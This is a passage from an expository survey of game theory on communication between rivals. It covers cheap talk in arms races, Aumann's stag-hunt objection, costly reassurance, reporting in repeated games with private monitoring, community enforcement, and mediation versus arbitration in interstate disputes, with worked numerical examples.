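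Baliga and Sjöström point to politicians who behaved like each of the three groups. Winston Churchill's proposal of a "naval holiday" for 1913 was a sincere Dove message, but Germany took a hawkish stance and the naval race continued. In 1935 Hitler signed an accord limiting his fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's, with no intention of keeping to it. Ronald Reagan, their example of a Hawk, called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded arms control agreements with it. His case fits the model less well, because a Hawk in the model reaches mutual restraint only with another Hawk, and Mikhail Gorbachev tried to be reassuring. The cases illustrate the strategies but do not show that the messages caused the outcomes.

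Even when talk can help, each state may ignore what the other says. Neither then gains by choosing its words carefully, and both arm as before. *Computing Equilibria of Semi-algebraic Economies Using Triangular Decomposition and Real Solution Classification* (2013) solved the game for evenly spread costs and found exactly two equilibria with the three-group arrangement when *d* is above 1 and µ is small. With *d* at 1.2, they exist only if µ is below about 0.082. In the second equilibrium of the example, the boundaries are 0.06 and 0.49. Both states hold back in about 45 per cent of encounters and deception falls to 6 per cent, but both arm in 49 per cent. As µ approaches zero, mutual restraint in this equilibrium rises only to about half of encounters.

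Reliable information would achieve much more than talk. Baliga and Sjöström note that the spiral requires doubt on both sides. If one state's cost became public in the example, both states could hold back in about 85 per cent of encounters, because the state with the known cost would have to fear only the determined aggressors. Revealing the other state's cost as well would raise this only to 90 per cent. If inspectors could check motives, verifying one side's could therefore help more than messages from both.

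Unenforced promises do not help in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Baliga and Sjöström accept that rivals may face this dilemma when striking first brings a large advantage, and that the problem is then to deter an attacker. They assume that arms races come from fear and do not try to show it. They also treat each state as a single decision-maker, although extremists within a state may provoke a rival to make it fearful.

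### Aumann's objection

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that talk may be worthless even in a stag hunt where both players know the payoffs. In his example, each player earns 9 if both cooperate and 7 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player earns 0 and the other earns 8. Cooperating is worthwhile only if a player is at least 87.5 per cent sure that the other will cooperate.

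Suppose the players agree to cooperate. Like the hunter who has already decided to chase the rabbit, a player who plans to break the agreement wants the other to keep it, because the player breaking it then gets 8 instead of 7. That player makes the same promise as an honest one, so neither player can tell from the promise what the other will do.

The argument depends on the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. If it were 6 instead of 8, a player who planned to defect would prefer the other to defect too, and so would have no reason to promise cooperation. A promise would then be good evidence that the player planned to cooperate.

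Aumann's reasoning shows that a player need not believe a promise, but believing it is not necessarily a mistake. If each player expects the other to keep the agreement, both do best to keep it. The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin wrote in 1996 that they found his argument strong but suspected that players would manage to cooperate anyway. Experimenters have since studied this question in the laboratory.

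In Baliga and Sjöström's model too, every state wants its rival to hold back, whatever its own plans. Talk conveys information because states differ in how much they value knowing what the rival will do. If saying Hawk did not make the rival's action certain, every state would say Dove, and Aumann's conclusion would follow.

Players have less reason to mislead each other if they can undo the effects of each other's actions. Fey, Kim and Rothenberg (2007), in *Pre-play Communication in Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, studied two players who each have private information and choose how much to do, such as how much to spend on weapons. If their choices have no limits, each can usually offset the other's action completely and has nothing to gain by lying, so they can share everything they know. But when choices are limited, as when spending cannot fall below zero or exceed a budget,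 messages may convey less information or none. Talk is more promising when each player wants to do more as the other does more, as in an arms race, than when each wants to do less, as when allies share the cost of defence.

### When the doubt is about the situation

Rivals can also fail to cooperate when neither doubts the other's motives. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) modelled two states that are unsure whether military technology favours attack or defence. They face a prisoner's dilemma if it favours attack and a stag hunt if it favours defence. Each state has its own slightly inaccurate reading of the technology, and a higher reading is stronger evidence that it favours defence.

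Suppose there were some lowest reading at which either state would cooperate. A state with that reading thinks there is an even chance that its rival's reading is lower, in which case the rival will defect. The state can therefore be at most 50 per cent confident that its rival will cooperate. If it needs to be more confident than that, as in Aumann's example, it will defect. So no such lowest reading exists, and neither state cooperates at any reading.

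This is true even if both states have readings so high that each is certain they are in a stag hunt, and certain that the other is certain. At some further step in this chain of beliefs the certainty ends, and the fear of defection that arises there spreads back through the earlier steps. Acharya and Ramsay treat the chain as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how others see them, and do not claim that leaders reason through all of it. They think it fits the outbreak of the First World War better than that of the Second, when Germany really did want to overturn the existing order.

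They then let the states talk. If only one can speak, both still defect, even if the speaker can choose from any finite number of messages. If both can speak but each has only two messages, the chance of cooperation is still zero when cooperation is risky enough. Their proof covers cases where each state must be more than 87.5 per cent confident that the other will cooperate before it does so itself, and where a state that defects still gains if the other cooperates. Aumann's objection depends on this second condition, and they show that talk can restore cooperation in some games where it does not hold.

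Baliga and Sjöström reached a more hopeful result because each state in their model has its own cost of arming, which gives different states different reasons for choosing a message. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, the technology is the same for both states, and the differences between states with different readings do not make honesty worthwhile. But Acharya and Ramsay's negative results cover particular cases, and they could not rule out that richer two-way talk would work. Even without talk, cooperation can be an equilibrium in their model if states need less than 50 per cent confidence to cooperate, but the model does not predict which real crises meet that condition.

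### Reassurance that costs something

A rival can learn more from a gesture that an aggressor would not want to copy. Such a gesture can reassure the rival if, as Kydd's condition requires, trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

Suppose two players hold a trial round before the main one, with stakes that are a fraction *a* of those in the main round. Each player is either a stag hunter, with the stag hunt payoffs used earlier, or greedy, with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Each thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is a stag hunter, so neither would cooperate if there were just one round. They agree that stag hunters will cooperate in the trial, and again in the main round if both players cooperated in the trial.

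A greedy player who cooperates in the trial gives up *a*, but gains 2 in the main round if the other player is a stag hunter, by earning 3 instead of 1. The chance of that is 20 per cent, so the gain averages 0.4, and a greedy player will not imitate a stag hunter if *a* is above 0.4. A stag hunter who cooperates in the trial gains *a* + 2 over both rounds if the other player is also a stag hunter, and loses *a* otherwise. At the same odds, cooperating is worthwhile if *a* is below about 0.67. A trial with stakes between 40 and 67 per cent of those in the main round therefore lets stag hunters identify each other and cooperate.

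To earn trust, a player has to make a gesture that carries a risk a stag hunter minds less than a greedy player does. Simply wasting money would not work with these payoffs, because a greedy player would pay as much as a stag hunter to be trusted. Reassurance is possible even when trust is very low, but the players then have to choose the size of the gesture more precisely. If each thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the other is a stag hunter, the stakes in the trial must be between 10 and 11 per cent of those in the main round. Yoder and Haynes found strong laboratory support for the direction of the effects Kydd predicted.

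Costly gestures also work only if the parties can divide the decision into stages. A state cannot reassure a rival with a small first step if taking that step could destroy the state. Where a trial is possible, a stag hunter that meets a greedy rival still loses something, but less than it would by trusting a false Dove in the main round.

### Private and public reassurance

A government can reassure a rival through a private channel or in front of an audience. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025, preprint) compares the two in a model of two groups whose members meet over many generations. Each group is permanently either normal, with the preferences of a stag hunter, or bad, and a bad group always chooses conflict. In each period, an older member of one group meets a younger member of the other. The younger one sees what the older one did, sometimes wrongly, and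 remembers only that when it becomes the older one.

Before either side acts, the older member can pay to send a private reassurance. Normal members send one only if they remember seeing conflict, and bad members sometimes imitate them. Reassurance prevents some conflicts between normal groups, but only if its cost is within a certain range. If it costs too much, nobody sends it. A free reassurance conveys no information, because only one side speaks and every sender wants the other side to hold back.

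The lower end of that range is uncertain. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov describe an equilibrium in which reassurance requires little sacrifice, and a normal sender makes that sacrifice but then chooses conflict. A receiver who expected this would not trust the message, so it does not seem to be an equilibrium. Their formulas also leave out what a sender loses by holding back against a bad group. The general point that reassurance must require enough sacrifice still holds, but the exact limits are probably wrong.

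Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's argument about publicity is better supported. Suppose a reassurance and its result might leak. If they do and both sides held back, everyone learns that both groups are normal, because a bad group never holds back, and the groups' descendants can cooperate from then on. If the leak reveals that the reassurance failed, later generations may expect conflict and therefore choose it, even if both groups are normal. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov call the first outcome a peace trap and the second a conflict trap. Equilibria leading to each exist under the same conditions, however small the chance of a leak, so the model cannot predict which one the groups will reach.

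They recommend public pledges where institutions can get people to see one success as a reason for lasting trust, and private channels elsewhere. A government would have to judge in advance how both publics would react to a failure, and the model includes no method for doing this.

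## Talking during the relationship: pooled observations and the cost of communicating

Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can tell each other what they have observed, as well as their motives and plans. Sharing observations matters most under private monitoring, when each has seen different evidence.

### Why private evidence is hard to act on

Suppose two wholesalers have agreed to keep their prices high. Each sees only its own sales, and even if neither cheats, each has a 5 per cent chance of a bad month, independently of the other. They plan to start a price war after any bad month.

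Now one of them has a bad month. If it believes that the other is following the plan, it must attribute the bad month to chance. It also knows that the other probably had a normal month and so will keep its price high. A firm that was willing to cooperate when it was certain its rival would do the same will nearly always be willing when it is 95 per cent certain, so it ignores the bad month. But if both firms ignore bad months, either can cheat without being punished. Green and Porter's cartel avoids this problem because all its members see the same market price, so each knows that the others are starting a price war too.

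Two articles in the same issue of *Econometrica* showed that talk can solve the problem. Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, and Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, let players report their signals publicly and then act on the reports. Both articles prove folk theorems for three or more players, provided the other players' signals are good enough to detect one player's deviation. For two players, Compte found that patient players can almost always come close to full cooperation.

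The players also need a reason to report honestly. The solution is to arrange future play so that no player's payoff depends on what it reports about others. If the reports of A and B determine whether C is punished, and neither gains or loses from the punishment, neither has a reason to lie. This is easier with three players than with two, because in a pair the player making the report usually gains or loses from the punishment. Compte also found that players give up less of their payoffs to deter cheating if they delay their reports. A cartel that reviews a year's figures together is less likely to mistake bad luck for cheating than one that judges each month separately. *Folk Theorem with Communication* (Obara, 2005) extended Compte's technique to correlated signals.

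### When only talk will do

These theorems show that patient players can cooperate if they talk, but not that they need to talk. *Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Awaya, 2021) gives an example in which cooperation requires talking.

The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, with 1 subtracted from each. With time measured in years, each player earns 1 a year if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 a year and the cooperator loses 1. Both players discount the future at 5 per cent a year. Each receives a private signal about once every five years, whatever either of them does, and usually both receive it at the same moment. Signals that reach only one player occur on average once a century if both cooperate and once a decade if either defects.

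Without talk, both players always defect, because neither can tell from their own signals whether the other is cooperating. Those signals arrive at the same rate either way.

With talk, the players report at short intervals whether they have just received a signal. A disagreement between the reports is now evidence of cheating, because it is ten times as common when somebody defects. Suppose the players hold a public lottery after each disagreement and end cooperation for good with a probability of 62.5 per cent. If both cooperate, cooperation ends at a rate of 0.01 × 0.625, or 0.00625 a year. The average payoff is

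0.05 / (0.05 + 0.00625) = 0.889.

A player who always defects earns 2 a year while the other cooperates, but brings the end ten times as close. Its average payoff is

2 × 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.0625) = 0.889.

Since defecting earns no more than cooperating, neither player has a reason to defect. With a lower probability of ending cooperation, defection would pay. With a higher one, the players would lose more to false alarms than they need to. Awaya proved that as the interval between reports shrinks, the best payoff with talk approaches at least

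1 − *g*/(*R* − 1),

where *g* is the extra payoff from defecting against a cooperator (1 in this example) and *R* is the number of times more frequent disagreements are when somebody defects (10). If defection only doubled the rate of disagreement, this figure would fall to zero.

Nobody can check the reports, but each player does best to tell the truth if the other does. Each player wants the two reports to agree, and its own signal is the best guide to what the other will report.

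| Report | Chance of disagreement if both cooperated | Chance of disagreement if either defected |
|---|---|---|
| Admits a signal | 2.5% | 25% |
| Conceals a signal | 97.5% | 75% |
| Admits there was no signal | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Invents a signal | close to 100% | close to 100% |

Even a defector does best to report honestly, so lying would not help it hide the defection. But the players must report at the same time, because a defector that heard the other's report first could repeat it.

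As with Green and Porter's price wars, every punishment in equilibrium follows a false alarm that both players would gain by overlooking.

### Where telling disagreements come from

Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, describe a situation that produces this pattern of signals. Two partners each research whether a market will rise or fall, and both outcomes are equally likely. A partner who does the work is right 99 per cent of the time, and one who shirks is only guessing. Neither can tell from its own answer whether the other has worked. But if they compare answers, they will disagree about 2 per cent of the time when both have worked and half the time when at least one has shirked.

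*On Communication and Collusion* (Awaya and Krishna, 2016) models firms that see neither their rivals' prices nor their rivals' sales. The firms' sales move together when they charge similar prices, and less so when one secretly undercuts the others. Under certain conditions, the firms can collude almost perfectly if they tell each other their sales, but not if they stay silent. This may help explain why real cartels exchanged sales figures that their members could not verify.

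Larger groups cannot treat every disagreement as a sign of cheating. If ten partners each reach the right answer 99 per cent of the time, they will all agree about 90 per cent of the time, but 50 partners will all agree only about 60 per cent of the time. Demanding unanimity can also discourage honesty, because a player who sees an unusual signal may do better to report a common one that the others are more likely to have seen. Awaya and Krishna therefore designed a scoring rule that makes punishment more likely the further apart the reports are. When the signals are ordered, so that a higher one leads a player to expect higher signals from the others, each player gets the best expected score by reporting as accurately as it can.

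### Cooperating in silence

Talking does not enlarge the set of equilibria if players already see the same things and can base their decisions on a public lottery. Sugaya (2011) proved in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* that even when signals are private, the folk theorem generally holds without communication if each player can receive enough different signals.

This does not contradict Awaya and Krishna, because Sugaya's players can be as patient as the proof requires, while theirs have a fixed δ. Awaya and Krishna derived a limit on what silent players can achieve at a given δ. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, it implies that each player can cooperate in no more than a share

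6ηδ²/(1 − δ)

of periods, if earlier periods count for more. Here η measures the quality of monitoring, as the largest change that one player's deviation can make to the probability of what the other sees. If η is one in a thousand, silent players can cooperate at most about 5 per cent of the time when δ is 0.9, and at most about 59 per cent when δ is 0.99. When δ is 0.995 the limit exceeds 100 per cent and no longer rules anything out. Talk is therefore most valuable to rivals who have poor evidence about each other and are only moderately patient.

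Awaya made a similar point with a second version of the example, in which a player's signals become slightly more frequent when the other player defects. The proof that silent players must defect still works at a discount rate of 5 per cent but fails at 3 per cent or less.

Some players can cooperate without talking or having any way to detect cheating. Awaya and Krishna describe a variant of rock–paper–scissors in which two players who choose the same option earn 10 each. If they choose differently, one earns 11 and the other nothing. Whenever their choices match, both privately receive the same random signal, which tells them what to choose next. A player who cheats to earn 11 no longer receives the same signal as the other, so cannot be sure of matching the other's next choice. This loss deters cheating if δ is at least 3/11, although nobody ever learns who cheated.

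Talk can also be useless, as Awaya and Krishna show by reversing the signals in their main example. The players' signals now usually match when both defect and are unrelated otherwise. If a player defects against a cooperator, the signals stay unrelated. A player who secretly joins a defector makes the signals match, but can hide this by reporting the result of a coin toss instead of the true signal. Cooperation is impossible at any δ, with or without talk. Comparing reports helps only if cheating changes the combined evidence in a way the cheat cannot disguise.

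Sharing more information can make cooperation harder. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* presents a theory of why transparency usually helps firms collude but privacy sometimes benefits cartels. A firm that knows more about its rivals may also be better able to judge when cheating would be profitable.

### Communities with a few incorrigible members

In a large community, people may need to know how a stranger has treated others. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *Communication and Community Enforcement*, studied a population whose members meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma. Members recognise one another, and each has a small chance of being a bad type, who never cooperates.

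Suppose 1,000 traders each meet one partner a day, with a daily δ of 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance that any trader is bad. Earlier models by Michihiro Kandori and Glenn Ellison relied on contagion, in which anyone who sees a defection starts defecting against everybody. This strongly deters cheating, because cooperation collapses as fast as possible. But the chance that none of the 1,000 traders is bad is only about one in 23,000, so cooperation would almost certainly collapse even if nobody else cheated. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved in a companion paper, *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, that cooperation is impossible in large populations of this kind if the players are anonymous.

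Traders who can recognise each other can limit punishment to those who cheated them. But a trader meets any given partner about once every 999 days, and a payoff that far away has almost no weight at a δ of 0.99. Other traders must therefore join in the punishment, so they need to know who cheated.

Without talk, a trader learns each day only whether that day's partner cooperated. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that the number of such observations needed to keep track of everyone grows in proportion to the population. In a large population, traders would identify cheaters too late for punishment to deter anyone. As the population becomes large relative to 1/(1 − δ), which is 100 in this example, the average payoff falls to that of permanent defection.

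If traders can talk, each can keep a blacklist and share it with every partner before they trade. The number of traders who know of an offence can at most double each day, so the news takes at least ten days to reach 1,000 people. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that it is unlikely to take much longer, because the time needed grows only with the logarithm of the population. Even if exclusion began after 20 days, the offender's discounted loss would be 82 per cent of the loss from immediate exclusion. Their theorems describe what happens as populations grow and players become more patient, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and do not give exact thresholds.

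Traders have no reason either to lie or to tell the truth about others, because a blacklist affects only how people treat those on it, and traders don't list themselves. But a trader with a grudge, or one who would profit from a competitor's exclusion, might well lie. Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge that economists know little about how well such systems withstand malicious reports.

Simple blacklists can also fail if the traders discover that nearly everyone is bad. If two honest traders then met, they would not expect to meet again for years, so they would have little reason to cooperate. Sugaya and Wolitzky constructed an exact equilibrium in which traders cooperate only after learning that enough others are not bad. Each report lists everyone who has passed it on, so listeners can disregard it if it came through the person it is about. Sugaya and Wolitzky warn that these complicated strategies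 should not be read as a description of how people behave.

In a 2020 draft, Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that talk makes cooperation possible in such populations only if messages are detailed enough to cover the individual reputations of a substantial share of the members, so a general warning that somebody has cheated is not enough. With a central register, traders need much less information. Even an infinite population can cooperate if the register gives each trader the standing of that day's partner, because that is the one fact that matters for the trader's next decision.

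A register is less useful if people control their own entries. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Harry Pei, 2024) studies anonymous players who choose whether to disclose signals about their past actions. Players who expect to live long enough almost never cooperate. This reverses the usual lesson that a longer future helps cooperation, and suggests that a voluntary reporting scheme may need someone other than its members to keep the records.

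Traders don't have to talk at the moment they trade. Sugaya and Wolitzky found that members of a community can cooperate even when they talk to one set of people and trade with another, as long as they trade often and news spreads quickly. Cooperation fails if they trade too rarely with any one partner to enforce cooperation in pairs, and talk much more rarely still. The cost of communicating can therefore determine whether a community cooperates.

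### What a lower cost of talking changes

Suppose two players in the original prisoner's dilemma can see each other's actions only by paying a fee *f* each period to maintain a shared channel. Both use grim trigger. A player who cooperates earns 2 − *f* in every period. If a defector skips the fee, it earns 3 once and 1 in each later period. Cooperating is at least as good when

(2 − *f*)/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ),

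which simplifies to δ ≥ (1 + *f*)/2.

| Fee per period | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation | Expected number of meetings at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 20 |

Cutting the fee from 0.5 to 0.1 therefore makes cooperation possible for players whose δ is between 0.55 and 0.75. A fee of 1 would consume the entire gain from cooperation, so players could not cooperate however patient they were. The fee matters less if a defector has to pay it in the period when it cheats. The condition is then δ ≥ 1/(2 − *f*), and the same cut lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.53.

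Very patient players can cope with much higher costs by checking less often. Suppose that checking what the other player did costs 5, which is more than anyone can earn in a period. After each round, the players hold a public lottery, and with probability one in ten both are supposed to check. Cooperation then earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 per period on average, still more than the 1 from mutual defection. If a defector never checks and the other player catches it one time in ten, the threat of permanent defection deters cheating when δ is at least about 0.97.

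This calculation assumes that players check whenever the lottery calls for it. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs*, showed why they might not. A player that is certain the other has cooperated learns nothing new by checking, so it will save the money if nobody can see whether it checked. Both players reason this way, so nobody checks and cheating becomes profitable. Grim trigger cannot solve this problem, because it makes each player's action entirely predictable.

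In Miyagawa and colleagues' solution, players sometimes choose their actions at random, in a way that makes each player's best next move depend on what the other has just done. This gives each player a reason to pay for the information. They proved that sufficiently patient players can achieve the outcomes of the folk theorem without talking, however much each observation costs. The proof requires that the players' payoffs can vary independently, which is a usual condition, and that each player's actions have some effect on the free, noisy signals that others receive. The cost still affects how patient the players must be, so cheaper communication or observation is most useful to rivals who are not patient enough to rely on occasional checks.

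Lowering the cost of a message can also make it less convincing. A player who pays 0.5 every period to keep a channel open gives some evidence that it expects the relationship to last, because a player planning to defect would rather save the money. A payment of 0.1 is weaker evidence, and a free message provides no such evidence. Free reports of shared events can still be credible because another observer may contradict them, but this check doesn't apply to a player's stated intentions, which nobody else can observe.

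## Mediators who can only listen and recommend

When a state admits something in direct talks, its rival hears it. A mediator who listens to each side in confidence can decide what each learns about the other. Even a mediator with no force and no independent information can sometimes use this control to help rivals reach outcomes they could not reach by talking directly.

### Telling each player only its own part

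Suppose two states claim the same fishing ground and must each decide whether to send a fleet. A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B sends a fleet |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A sends a fleet | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each state does best to send its fleet if the other holds back, and to hold back if the other sends its fleet. Mutual restraint is therefore not an equilibrium. The states could toss a coin in public to decide who fishes, which would give each an average of 4.5.

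A mediator can do better by choosing at random, with equal chances, between three plans: both states hold back, only A sends a fleet, or only B does. It then privately tells each state only its own part of the plan. A state told to send its fleet knows that the other was told to hold back, so it earns 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A state told to hold back thinks the other is equally likely to have received either instruction, so it earns 4 on average by obeying and 3.5 by disobeying. Both states therefore obey, and each earns an average of 5. If the mediator announced the whole plan, the states would not both hold back, because each would know that the other was holding back and would send its fleet to earn 7.

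Aumann introduced this kind of arrangement in 1974 as correlated equilibrium. A rule draws a recommendation for each player, and each player, knowing only its own, does best to follow it if the others follow theirs. This cannot help rivals in a prisoner's dilemma played once, who need a third party that can act for them or penalise them.

The economist Roger Myerson extended the idea to players with private types. According to his revelation principle, if players can reach an outcome in equilibrium through any scheme of messages, they can also reach it by each privately reporting their type to a mediator, who then recommends an action to each, with no player gaining by lying or disobeying. The mediator can do on a player's behalf whatever a player of the reported type would have done in the original scheme. Lying to the mediator is therefore like imitating another type in the original scheme,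 which would not have benefited the player either. A theorist looking for the best possible mediator has to consider only schemes in which no player gains by lying or disobeying.

### Two rivals of unknown strength

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) uses this principle to compare mediators with arbitrators. Two states dispute a prize worth 1, which war would shrink to θ. Each state is strong with probability *q* and weak otherwise, and only that state knows which. If two states of the same strength fight, each expects half of what remains. If a strong state fights a weak one, the strong state expects a share *p* of what remains, which is worth more than half the original prize.

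Suppose that θ is 0.8, *p* is 0.75 and *q* is 0.4. In a war between equals, each state gets 0.4. In a war between unequals, the strong state gets 0.6 and the weak one 0.2. Every pair could find a split that both prefer to war. But a strong state that doesn't know whether its opponent is strong expects 0.52 from fighting, so it will refuse an equal split. If strong states receive more, weak ones have a reason to claim to be strong.

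A third party can discourage this lie by sometimes leaving the two states to fight when both claim to be strong. A weak state that lies then risks a war it will probably lose. The table shows the best schemes for these numbers.

| Pair | Share of pairs | Direct talks | Arbitrator | Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 36% | equal split | equal split | equal split |
| One strong, one weak | 48% | 0.6 to the strong state | 0.575 to the strong state | 0.6 to the strong state three times in four, otherwise an equal split |
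| Both strong | 16% | war in 83% of cases, otherwise an equal split | war in 62.5% of cases, otherwise an equal split | war in 62.5% of cases, otherwise an equal split |
| Overall chance of war | | 13.3% | 10% | 10% |

Under the arbitrator's scheme, a weak state earns 0.47 on average whether it tells the truth or lies, so it has no reason to lie. A mediator cannot copy this scheme, because a strong state that received a recommendation of 0.575 would realise that its opponent was weak and would fight to get 0.6 instead.

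The mediator solves this problem by sometimes hiding the opponent's weakness. It recommends an equal split to a strong state in some cases where the opponent is weak and in some where the opponent is strong. With these numbers, a strong state that receives that recommendation is equally likely to face either type, so it would expect 0.5 from fighting, the same as it gets by accepting. Against a weak opponent, a strong state receives 0.6 three times in four and 0.5 otherwise, for an average of 0.575, exactly what the arbitrator would have imposed.

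The mediator matches the arbitrator because both give a strong state only as much as it expects from fighting. The arbitrator gives it 0.52, just enough to make it take part. The mediator's offer of 0.6 equals what the state would earn by fighting an opponent it knew to be weak, and if the mediator gives up, the state does fight. The equal split it receives in the remaining cases must therefore also be worth as much to it as fighting. Hörner and colleagues proved that the best mediator in their model always prevents as many wars as the best arbitrator, so the power to enforce a settlement prevents no additional wars.

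### When direct talks do as well

In the version with direct talks, the states simultaneously announce their strength to each other, and a public lottery then decides whether the conference succeeds. A weak state that admits its weakness to a strong one gets at most 0.4. It is therefore more tempted to lie, and the conference has to fail more often to deter lying.

Two ratios determine when a mediator improves on this. Let λ be *q*/(1 − *q*), the odds that a state is strong, and let

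γ = (*p*θ − 1/2) / (1/2 − θ/2).

γ is what a strong state gains by fighting a weak one instead of splitting equally, divided by what it loses by fighting another strong one. If λ is at least γ, strong opponents are common enough for everyone to accept an equal split, and nobody needs a mediator. If λ is between γ/2 and γ, a mediator does strictly better than direct talks. In the example γ is 1, so this range means that between a third and a half of states are strong.

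If fewer states are strong, the mediator has no advantage in the example. It has to let every pair of strong states fight, so a strong state that received an equal split would know its opponent was weak.

When war is very destructive or strength gives little advantage, γ is below 1, and a mediator does better at any λ below γ. The danger in this case is that a strong state will pretend to be weak, learn from the proposal that its opponent is weak, and attack. The mediator prevents this by sometimes recommending unequal splits to two weak states.

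These comparisons assume a single exchange of messages. Hörner and colleagues found no benefit from a second round in simulations, but they could not rule out that longer talks would help. Alessandra Casella and co-authors have since tested the advantage of mediation in the laboratory.

### The threat to walk away

In the example, the mediator must abandon talks between two strong states five times in eight, even though both would accept half the prize. If it always arranged a settlement, a weak state would earn 0.545 by claiming to be strong and 0.47 by telling the truth, so the mediator would learn nothing from its reports. Kydd objected in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) that a mediator who wants to prevent conflict could not credibly let one happen after learning enough to stop it. Hörner and colleagues accept that mediators who cannot commit to quitting may do no better than direct talks.

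A mediator who handles many disputes has a reputation to protect. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2017), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, interviewed Gianluca Esposito, a Council of Europe official who had taken part in mediation connected with the Bosnian war. He confirmed that mediators understand the importance of a credible threat to quit. One interview is weak evidence that they carry out this threat. But mediation can still work if some mediators are known to give in, because those who can hold firm can restore the deterrent by quitting more often, provided that weak resolve is not too common.

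### When a go-between adds nothing

Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, found no advantage in using a mediator who knows only what the disputants say. In their model, the secret is how much a war would cost a state, and both sides know who is likely to win.

Suppose state 1 would win a war for a prize worth 1 with probability 0.4, and would lose 0.1 by fighting. State 2 would lose either 0.1 or 0.5 by fighting, with equal probability, and only state 2 knows which. War would therefore earn state 2 either 0.5 or 0.1, respectively. State 1 makes a single demand, which state 2 can accept or answer with war. State 2 would always accept a demand for 0.5. It would accept a demand for 0.9 only if it would lose 0.5 by fighting, and otherwise it would go to war, which is worth 0.3 to state 1. Demanding 0.9 therefore earns an average of 0.6 for state 1, so it makes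 that demand, and war follows half the time.

Suppose state 2 can confide in a mediator. If the mediator passes on the truth, a high-cost state 2 that tells the truth faces a demand for 0.9 and keeps 0.1. If it claims its cost is low, it keeps 0.5. It therefore lies to the mediator for the same reason it would lie to state 1. If the mediator does not pass on the truth, state 1 learns nothing and still demands 0.9.

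Fey and Ramsay proved that direct talks can reach every outcome that mediation can, in any such bargaining where each side may reject a settlement and fight. In their proof, each state announces its cost and a random number between 0 and 1. The states add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, which neither can predict or manipulate if the other chose at random. This gives them a fair lottery for choosing among the outcomes that the mediator might have recommended.

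This result is compatible with that of Hörner and colleagues because the two involve different secrets. An opponent's strength affects what a state would gain by fighting, so a mediator can make a settlement acceptable by leaving the state unsure how strong its opponent is. An opponent's cost of fighting does not affect that gain, so hiding it achieves nothing.

Fey and Ramsay also re-examined data on 688 disputes between states. They found that mediators without independent information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. This average could hide a benefit in disputes where the main secret was a state's strength. The result could also arise if mediators tend to get the hardest cases.

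Shuttle diplomacy may also help parties who do not know what a settlement is worth to them. In the model in *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024), a mediator helps each party discover this value over repeated private meetings. The parties can then always reach an efficient settlement, which a single round of mediation does not guarantee.

### Whether to believe a neutral mediator

Some mediators have information of their own. During a crisis between India and Pakistan in 1990, the American envoy Robert Gates shared intelligence and the results of war games to persuade both governments that neither would gain from war. But Kydd argued that the parties should not believe a neutral mediator who simply wants peace, because such a mediator would tell each side that the other was ready to fight even if it was not.

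Suppose a mediator in the previous example can find out state 2's cost with 90 per cent accuracy. If state 1 believes a report that the cost is high, it demands 0.9, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of war. If it believes a report that the cost is low, it demands 0.5 and there is no war. A mediator who cares only about peace will always report a low cost, so state 1 will ignore the report.

A mediator who shares state 1's interests will report honestly. Demanding 0.9 earns state 1 an average of 0.84 when the cost is probably high but only 0.36 when it is probably low, while the safe demand earns 0.5 in either case. State 1 can therefore trust the mediator's advice, and the overall chance of war falls from 50 to 5 per cent. A mediator who also dislikes war for its own sake will still be honest, as long as its additional loss from a war is less than 3.4.

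Kydd's main cases fit this reasoning. In 1982 the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, who sympathised with Britain, had an envoy warn the Argentine leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands, but Galtieri did not believe the warning. In 1999 Viktor Chernomyrdin, the envoy of a Russian government friendly to Serbia, warned Slobodan Milošević that NATO was preparing a ground invasion, and Milošević accepted NATO's terms. But NATO had already been bombing Serbia for weeks, which gave Milošević another reason to believe the warning and to give in.

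Mediators may also be credible for reasons other than shared interests. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that democratic mediators face worse consequences for deception because their news media are more likely to expose it.

### Peace talks that encourage arming

All these models take the rivals' strength as given. Meirowitz and colleagues let each state first decide in secret whether to become strong, at a cost *k*, and then bargain as in the model of Hörner and colleagues. War between strong states is the main penalty for arming, so talks that prevent such wars can make arming more attractive.

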